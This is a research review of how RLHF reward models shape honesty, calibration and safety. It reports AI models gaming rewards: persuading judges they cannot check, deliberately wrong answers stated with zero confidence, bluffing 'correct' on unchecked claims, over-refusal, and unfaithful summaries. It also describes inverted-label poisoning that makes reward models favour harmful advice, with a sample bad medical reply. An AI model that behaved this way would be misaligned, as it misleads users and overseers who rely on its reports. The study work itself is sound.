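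Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the other two settings. They also found cut-off text in about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

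In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the original team replies that many developers truncate texts for lack of computing power. They deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That fairly describes much annotation work, but the original paper presented the setup as ordinary RLHF without mentioning the truncation or the withheld passages. The question-answering results are therefore weak evidence that RLHF usually teaches models to mislead. They are better evidence of what happens when the judge can't check an answer and the model can't work it out, since persuasion is then the only way to raise the score.

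Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong answers with a probe that had almost perfectly detected a model trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. On their own models, the probe did little better than guessing, possibly because these models often didn't internally represent their answers as wrong, which would leave the probe nothing to detect.

### Hedging in the data and in use

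The worked example assumed that annotators have no bias against hedging. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested this on four public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and WebGPT. Hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe" appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Phrases like "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected responses, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Annotators therefore chose plain statements slightly more often than responses that expressed either doubt or certainty.

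A public reward model trained on these datasets favored plain answers over hedged ones much more strongly than the labels did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged openings predicts that annotators would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Unfinished answers are unusual input for a reward model, so the gap could be smaller for complete responses.

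Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty. The counts alone can't establish this, because hedged answers may also be worse. In the same paper, nine chatbots from 2023 answered multiple-choice questions correctly 53% of the time when they expressed certainty and 32% when they hedged. An annotator who cared only about accuracy would therefore also reject more hedged answers than confident ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need pairs that give the same answer with and without hedging.

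The preference for plain statements matters because readers take them as confident. In another experiment, 25 people saw the opening words of an assistant's answers to questions about obscure capitals and decided whether to rely on the assistant or look the answer up. They relied on it about 90% of the time when it either expressed certainty or made a plain statement, and about 10% of the time when it hedged. A policy that only drops its hedges will therefore sound nearly as confident as one that expresses certainty.

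Misplaced confidence also had lasting effects. In a version with 50 rounds and feedback after each one, the assistant gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right decision in 76% of rounds during the miscalibrated phase and recovered only to 86% afterwards, when the assistant's wording was accurate again. A second group, which saw five hedged answers that were right, did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%.

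However, more hedging is not always more honest. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, treats systematic hedging as a way to game the judge, since a vague caption makes few claims that can be marked wrong. Its reward allows some uncertain phrases, and more in longer captions. Each phrase over the limit cuts the reward by about 10%, and five cut it by 39%. This can discourage blanket hedging, but it penalizes excess uncertain phrases even when the image is unclear.

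### Reward models that favor high numbers

Confidence stated as a number is easier to study than confidence expressed in phrases, because a researcher can change the number without changing the answer. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this with RewardBench responses in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They specified in the reward model's input that answers should include a confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random number from 7 to 10 to one copy of each response and from 0 to 3 to another. The reward models they tested consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher number, whether the response was good or bad.

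Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage. PPO-M retrains the reward model on pairs with random confidence numbers attached. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

so the reward model learns to favor high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C keeps the old reward model but removes the stated confidence before scoring. It then computes

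reward = r + w(r − a)(s − 0.5)

where r is the score without the confidence statement, a is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. With that value of w, the formula simplifies to a + 2s(r − a). If the average is 1 and a response scores 3, the policy receives 5 for stating full confidence and 1 for stating none. If the response scores −1, it receives −3 for full confidence and 1 for none.

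The table shows the expected calibration error, here the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered without reasoning first.

| Test | Before RLHF | PPO | PPO with confidence requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
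| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

Ordinary PPO had a lower calibration error than the starting model on four of the six tests, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that PPO degrades calibration. But ordinary PPO training didn't include requests for the model to state its confidence. When the researchers added such requests and kept the original reward model, the error rose above the starting model's on five tests. This is the clearest sign in the table that the reward model's bias toward high stated confidence carries over to the policy.

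Both changes reduced the calibration error on every test, and accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of ordinary PPO's, but the model was still not well calibrated. On GSM8K, the PPO-C model got about 10% of the answers right and had a calibration error of 0.803. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 91%.

The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best policy states full confidence in any answer whose expected reward is above average and none in the rest. PPO-M trains the reward model to distinguish high confidence scores from low ones, but not 60% from 80%. Both methods also treat answers that people liked as correct, so they inherit every error the annotators missed.

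### Scoring confidence against outcomes

In 2021, Askell and colleagues expected honesty to need less human input than helpfulness and harmlessness because it is more objective, and they suggested calibration training on factual claims. Recent work has used such training for questions that have an answer key.

An answer key alone is not enough to train a model to be honest about its confidence. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, admitting ignorance scores the same as a wrong guess, so guessing can raise a model's reward but never lower it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calls this a key limitation of such training. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that this reward is not a proper scoring rule and expects it to produce overconfident models.

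Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtract the Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out to p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when the model states q = p. What remains is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

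A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the relevant paragraphs had been removed before training. The table also shows average results on six other tests.

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
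| Trained on right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate network predicting its accuracy | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Trained with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on whether its answers were right had an accuracy of 63%, and its stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points, the same error it would have if it claimed complete confidence in every answer. Adding the Brier penalty almost eliminated this error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other tests, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, though this was about half the starting model's error.

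Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* and report that models do it on practical datasets. They prove that the combined reward rules it out only if the penalty counts no more than correctness. If the penalty counts twice as much, an honest attempt with a 40% chance of success receives −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer receives 0. With a logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, even equal weights don't prevent the problem, because a deliberate error receives a higher average reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%.

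A second line of work starts from the decision to answer or abstain. In a quiz that Tan and colleagues credit to Kalai and colleagues, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages a rescaled version of this rule over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which yields the same reward that Damani and colleagues use. Giving some thresholds more weight produces other valid rewards. Tan and colleagues choose weights that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The trained models tended to err in the direction their reward penalized less.

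Other methods apply the score in different places. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model with a version of the Brier score applied directly to the probabilities the model gives each possible confidence value. *RL-ARC* (2026) also scores the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. None of these methods requires people to compare responses, but all of them require knowing whether the answer was right. They can teach a model how sure to be about a date or a sum, but they offer no direct way to score its confidence that a plan is wise or a poem is good.

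### Claims that a checker can't confirm

A task that a program can grade may still include claims that the program can't confirm. Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model can prove that a function is buggy by giving an input on which it fails, but no finite set of tests can prove that a function is correct. Their reward was therefore a fixed amount b for answering "correct", which they didn't check, and r for a bug report with a working example.

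If the model finds a working example with probability p, reporting a bug earns pr on average. One of their models had a p of 0.735, so with r at 1 and b at 0.8, it would earn more by calling a buggy program correct than by reporting the bug. They trained models on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, with pr above b in some runs and below it in others. The model ended up bluffing nearly all the time in most runs where pr was well below b, but in none where pr exceeded b. In a few runs where pr was just below b, the model recovered because it got better at proving its honest answers during training.

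Raising the reward for honest answers also helps only up to a point. When pr was three times b, the two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy. In the mathematics experiment, the unchecked verdict was "I don't know". If the reward for saying so exceeds the model's chance of being right, the model maximizes its reward by never answering, which resembles the over-refusal that harmlessness labels can produce. An annotator who approves any answer without a visible error is, in effect, also rewarding an unverified claim.

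### Giving honesty its own reward

Some preference datasets include separate honesty ratings. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and the more recent GPT-4o rated 270,000 pairs for Tülu 3, a family of open models. Both rated honesty as one of four qualities, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026). Language models may draw on more facts than a crowdworker, but they can share the errors of the models they rate.

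*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately, including honesty, for which it was fitted to UltraFeedback's ratings. Leng and colleagues found that ArmoRM and other reward models favor high stated confidence. The honesty score evidently didn't prevent this in ArmoRM, although they tested the model's overall preference and not the honesty score by itself.

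OpenAI has tried having a model report on its main answer in a second output that follows it. *How confessions can keep language models honest*, from OpenAI, calls this output a confession. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model lists the goals and constraints that its answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores only the confession.

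The OpenAI researchers Boaz Barak, Gabriel Wu, Jeremy Chen and Manas Joglekar (quoted in Willison, 2026) compare the confession to an anonymous tip line. A model that cheated on the task keeps the reward it got for cheating and can earn a further reward by admitting it, so it loses no reward by telling the truth. When a single score covers both the answer and the confession, however, admitting an error can lower that score by making the answer look worse.

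This removes one incentive to conceal errors, but the judge still has to recognize an honest confession. If the judge misses the same errors as before, a confession that reports no problems can score well after a flawed answer. The method also depends on whether the model can detect its own errors, because it can't report errors it doesn't detect. A small reproduction on the personal site abhishuoza, with a model of about 8 billion parameters, found that confessions became more honest with training, and that they stayed honest under instructions to conceal errors unless the prompt contained an explicit jailbreak. Their honesty depended heavily on whether the model could check its own answers.

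## Whether a reward model's judgement carries over to other goals

Developers usually test a reward model by holding out a random part of the comparisons, training on the rest and measuring how often the model scores the chosen response higher in the held-out part. The held-out prompts are new, but the prompts, responses and labels all come from the same sources as the training data. A high score therefore shows that the model has learned the preferences in this dataset, but not how it would judge a kind of harm the dataset leaves out, or whether a model trained on harmlessness can recognize an accurate answer.

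| Transfer | Train on | Test on |
|---|---|---|
| To new prompts | Most of a dataset | The rest of the same dataset |
| To new kinds of harm | Comparisons about cybercrime | Comparisons about violence |
| From one goal to another | Harmlessness labels | Accuracy or confidence calibration |

The cybercrime example comes from *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), which divides PKU-SafeRLHF into non-overlapping harm categories. A random split would put the same categories in both the training and test sets, so accuracy on the held-out pairs can measure only transfer to new prompts.

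A reward model's judgement can carry over poorly to a new dataset, even one nominally meant for the same goal. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others meant for the same goal. A small reward model, the teacher, labeled the training pairs for a larger one, and they measured how much more accurate the larger model was than its teacher. One model trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness comparisons was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its teacher on held-out pairs, but only 0.52 points more accurate on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. Such a drop doesn't always mean the reward model is flawed, because two datasets can define harmlessness differently.

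### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which several of the studies described earlier used, tests a reward model on more than one goal. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests that people had sent to chatbots. In five of the six categories, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one correct response among four, so guessing gets 25% right on average. The table shows results for two Skywork reward models and for LMUnit, a language model that acts as a judge.

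| Category | Prompts | Correct response | Skywork V2, Llama 8B | Skywork V2, Qwen 4B | LMUnit, Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Has no factual errors | 84.6 | 77.4 | 87.2 |
| Focus | 495 | Stays on topic | 98.4 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines when it should | 96.7 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right answer | 77.6 | 73.2 | 72.7 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 | 46.3 | 54.4 |
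| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers | 81.2 | 67.4 | 90.1 |

The ties category uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 4, "green" 3.5 and "brown" 1, the model meets both conditions. If "red" scores 6, "green" 2 and "brown" 1, it meets only the first, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to say "red" every time.

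All 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored 4 to 24 points higher on safety than on factuality. The categories differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that reward models are better at judging safety. The difference in how the models rank on the two is more informative. The model with the highest safety score, 96.9, scored 76.7 on factuality, while LMUnit scored highest on factuality but was well behind on safety. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, preference data from Skywork helped most with safety and focus, data from Tülu 3 helped most with factuality, and combining the two gave the best average.

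According to Malik and colleagues, each prompt in the safety category comes with one response that declines and three that comply, so a high safety score also doesn't rule out a tendency toward over-refusal.

To test whether its scores predict useful results, RewardBench 2 had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions. A reward model's average score on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its picks, and factuality was the most predictive category. None of the seven tests measured safety, so the correlation can't show that a reward model with a high safety score produces a safe policy.

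The benchmark was much less informative about policies trained with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced worse policies; these reward models had started from a different language model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a negative correlation between scores on the first RewardBench and RLHF results among top models. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead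 of downloading the finished reward model.

### Training on one goal and testing another

Reward models trained on only the helpfulness half or only the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF did worse than chance on the other half. But these two goals often require opposite responses, and other pairs of goals may be more compatible. There is little direct evidence, because few studies train a reward model on one goal and test its scores on another. Most train a policy and test its behavior, which may change for reasons largely unrelated to the reward model's judgement.

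*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained policies on either chat prompts or problems with checkable answers, using rewards from either a reward model or an automatic checker. Training on chat with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with a checker. Training with a checker improved open-ended answers only up to a point, whichever prompts were used. The mathematics result suggests that rewards learned from preferences can also improve correctness. However, the policies began as base models, which had only learned to predict text, and these may already have been able to solve many of the problems with little further training.

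In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behavior. Compared with a model given the same amount of training without those conversations, it also did better on tests outside medicine, including tests of deception and of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward). The rewards covered beneficial behavior in general, so the study is weaker evidence of what a narrow harmlessness label would teach.

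The evidence on confidence calibration concerns post-training as a whole, which is everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant. Most of the studies measure a model's confidence as the probability it assigns to its own answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested several model families on 22,267 factual questions. The base models made 38 to 104 high-confidence errors, and post-training greatly increased that number. In one 12-billion-parameter model, calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264.

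*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but calibration error by 13.1%. Putting the question in chat format added another 2.7% to the error, so the training labels aren't the only cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) blames developers' habit of measuring accuracy and ignoring calibration.

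Calibration also depends on the training method. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model stayed well calibrated when it learned by imitating sample answers, but became overconfident after DPO or reinforcement learning. The formula for the ideal policy shows how this can happen. Suppose that on many questions a model gives its top answer a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time. If a reward model scores that answer half a point above the only alternative and β is 0.1, the answer's odds grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The new policy gives the same answer a probability of 99.6% but is still right only 60% of the time.

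None of these studies isolates the effect of safety data, so it is unclear whether safety training helps or hurts confidence calibration. To find out, a developer could train two policies that differ only in whether their data includes safety examples, then measure their calibration on ordinary questions.

### Safety data and faithful summaries

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained two such policies but measured a different part of honesty, namely whether a model accurately reports what a document claims, even when the claim is false or offensive. Their test has 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim, which agrees with what models believe in one and contradicts it in the other. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim as written, with or without a separate disclaimer. It fails if it softens or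 reverses the claim without flagging the change.

Researchers repeated Tülu 3's post-training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with and without the safety data. The faithfulness gap is the share of summaries that are faithful when the claim agrees with the model's beliefs, minus the share when it doesn't.

| After DPO | All data | Safety data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Score on safety tests | 80.1 | 48.4 |
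| Score on capability tests | 64.3 | 59.1 |
| Faithfulness gap, safety topics | 40.4 points | 32.9 points |
| Faithfulness gap, facts and mathematics | 20.8 points | 25.0 points |
| Faithfulness gap, subjective topics | −0.9 points | 0.2 points |

Removing the safety data narrowed the gap on safety topics by 7.5 points, but 32.9 points remained, and the gap on facts and mathematics grew. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than that of Zahraei and colleagues, who call safety training a primary driver of unfaithful summaries on safety topics.

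They also examined the reward signal by scoring faithful and unfaithful responses with the public Tülu 3 reward model. Fixed templates kept the two responses in each of the 1,880 pairs similar in length and fluency.

| Topic | Faithful response scored higher | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective questions | 97.4% | 3.23 |
| Safety, all categories | 78.6% | 0.78 |
| Safety: health misinformation | 50.0% | 0.10 |
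| Safety: social bias, stated directly | 93.9% | 1.07 |
| Hard mathematics | 95.7% | 2.11 |
| False factual claims | 23.1% | −1.06 |

The average gap in favor of faithful responses was about four times as large on subjective questions as on safety topics. On health misinformation, the reward model showed no clear preference. When a document made a false factual claim, the reward model usually preferred the response that misreported the document. The unfaithful response is closer to the truth about the world, so a reward model that has learned to favor true statements may rate it as more honest.

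The result depends on how the researchers built the pairs. When they used summaries that models had written, the average gap on safety topics was −0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. The unfaithful summaries were fluent and well organized, which may have raised their scores. Zahraei and colleagues therefore conclude only that the reward for faithfulness is weaker on safety topics, not that the reward model scores unfaithful responses higher there.

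In a further experiment, they repeated the DPO stage with 1,119 pairs in which the chosen response faithfully summarized a claim that the model would dispute. This cut the overall faithfulness gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They didn't check whether the new training made the model less safe.

### How inverted labels spread

Earlier research found that training a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) looked for this effect in reward models by training them on inverted labels.

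They started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 and trained one copy on 1,000 comparisons about medical advice and another on 1,000 about financial advice. A language model wrote all the pairs of responses, and they labeled the harmful response in each pair as chosen. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The sound response tells the parent to have a medical professional see the child that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

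As a control, Puri and Prakash trained a third copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was chosen. They then tested every copy on 799 new pairs written by a different language model. The table shows how often each copy scored the harmful response higher.

| Advice about | Original | Politeness control | Inverted medical labels | Inverted financial labels |
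|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers | 0% | 9.0% | 86.0% | 98.0% |
| Finance | 0% | 3.0% | 83.0% | 100% |
| Home safety | 0% | 11.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Law | 0% | 13.0% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 22.2% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Relationships | 0% | 2.0% | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| Sports | 0% | 10.0% | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Technology and security | 0% | 6.0% | 86.0% | 98.0% |
| All eight | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |

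Excluding the domain each copy was trained on, the last two averages are 86.0% and 97.3%. The same experiment on the Qwen version of the reward model gave 91.5% and 95.7% across all eight domains, compared with 7.3% for its politeness control.

The Llama model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8 to 78.5 with the medical labels and to 79.0 with the financial ones. Both scores were still above the unmodified Qwen model's 77.9, so a developer choosing by score would have picked a model that prefers harmful advice. The safety score fell further, by 11.0 and 6.6 points, but remained above 85. One likely reason it stayed this high is that the benchmark's safety category tests whether a response should decline a request, while the pairs here contain ordinary questions with bad answers.

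Transfer was weaker on eight open-ended questions from the earlier research on emergent misalignment. The copies with inverted labels preferred the harmful response in 16.9% of pairs after medical training and 36.9% after financial training, compared with 0.5% for the original and 0.1% for the control. The rates for the inverted copies varied widely by question. They were 69% and 90% on a question about a husband, but 0% and 3% on one about historical figures. The models may therefore have learned something closer to "prefer bad advice" than to "prefer harm".

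It is surprising that 1,000 comparisons could reverse the judgement of a model that had learned from 26 million. Puri and Prakash trace the change to the angle between the last token's embedding and the direction of the scoring weights. In the original model, this angle averaged 77.9° for sound responses and 92.8° for harmful ones. The embeddings have a length of about 145, so this difference in angle produced a score gap of 37 points.

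Further training shrank the difference, even in the politeness control, where it fell to 1.2° without changing sign. With inverted labels, it changed sign and ended between 1.0° and 1.5°. Near a right angle, each degree corresponds to about 2.5 points, which matches the final gaps of 2.6 and 3.6 in favor of harmful responses. Narrow training had brought the two kinds of response so close that a small further rotation could reverse their order. Puri and Prakash haven't shown that this narrowing is necessary for the reversal.

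The control also shows that narrow training can have side effects without any harmful labels. Some of the control's 9.5% may come from style, because its chosen responses were longer, more hedged and less specific than the rejected ones, and the harmful responses in the test were also slightly more hedged than the sound ones.

These experiments are better evidence about sabotage than about ordinary labeling errors. Every label was wrong in the same direction, the pairs were synthetic, and both reward models came from one developer. Puri and Prakash also didn't train a policy against the altered models.

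### What helps judgement carry over

The spread from medicine to law and sports suggests that the reward model uses some of the same features to recognize bad advice in every domain. If so, correct labels in one domain could also improve its judgement in others. The experiment couldn't show this, because the original model already scored the sound response higher in every pair.

A simple example shows why shared features matter and how varied data can give them more weight. Suppose every rejected response about cybercrime gives usable instructions for causing harm and mentions malware, while the chosen response does neither. If the two features are equally strong and their weights start at zero, training lowers both weights equally. When the score gap reaches 3, each feature accounts for 1.5 points of it. In a comparison about violence, only the harmful instructions distinguish the two responses,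 so the gap is 1.5 and the predicted probability of the right choice falls from 95% to 82%.

Now suppose that the same number of comparisons covers ten kinds of harm, each with its own vocabulary. Every comparison changes the weight on harmful instructions, but only a tenth change the weight on malware. When the gap reaches 3, the weight on harmful instructions accounts for 2.73 points of it, and the model predicts the right choice on an eleventh kind of harm with a probability of 94%. The variety helps only because all the harms share a feature that the network can detect.

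Le and colleagues tried to preserve the original language model's useful features by penalizing the reward model when its embeddings drifted far from the original ones. In one case, this raised a model's advantage over its small teacher on HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons from 0.60 to 4.41 points. Another model, however, trained with the penalty on HelpSteer3-Preference, beat its teacher by 4.69 points on UltraFeedback but did 2.61 points worse than its teacher on HH-RLHF.

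Developers can also tell the reward model which criterion applies. Jiang and colleagues varied the written safety rules during training by dropping some and adding others that changed the correct label. The same response could then be safe under one policy and unsafe under another, so the model couldn't just memorize one set of rules. The model's success varied between two tests of configurable safety, with an F1 score of 94.6% on one and 75.8% on the other. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that break a rule with the share of violations that the model catches.

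The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) gets its criterion from several labeled comparisons, which it reads before judging a new pair. Its weights stay fixed. More examples raised its accuracy from 60.5% to 70.8% on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and judge correctly despite differences in style. The training loss also discourages certainty when there are few examples. At one of the tested settings, the ideal predicted probability for the chosen response is 67% after one example and 94% after sixteen.

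Instructions and examples make a reward model easier to adapt to a new goal, but someone still has to supply the examples. Neither can provide facts that the model lacks. A rule to prefer answers with the right degree of confidence is useful only if the reward model can estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, and training on harmlessness labels does little to teach it that.
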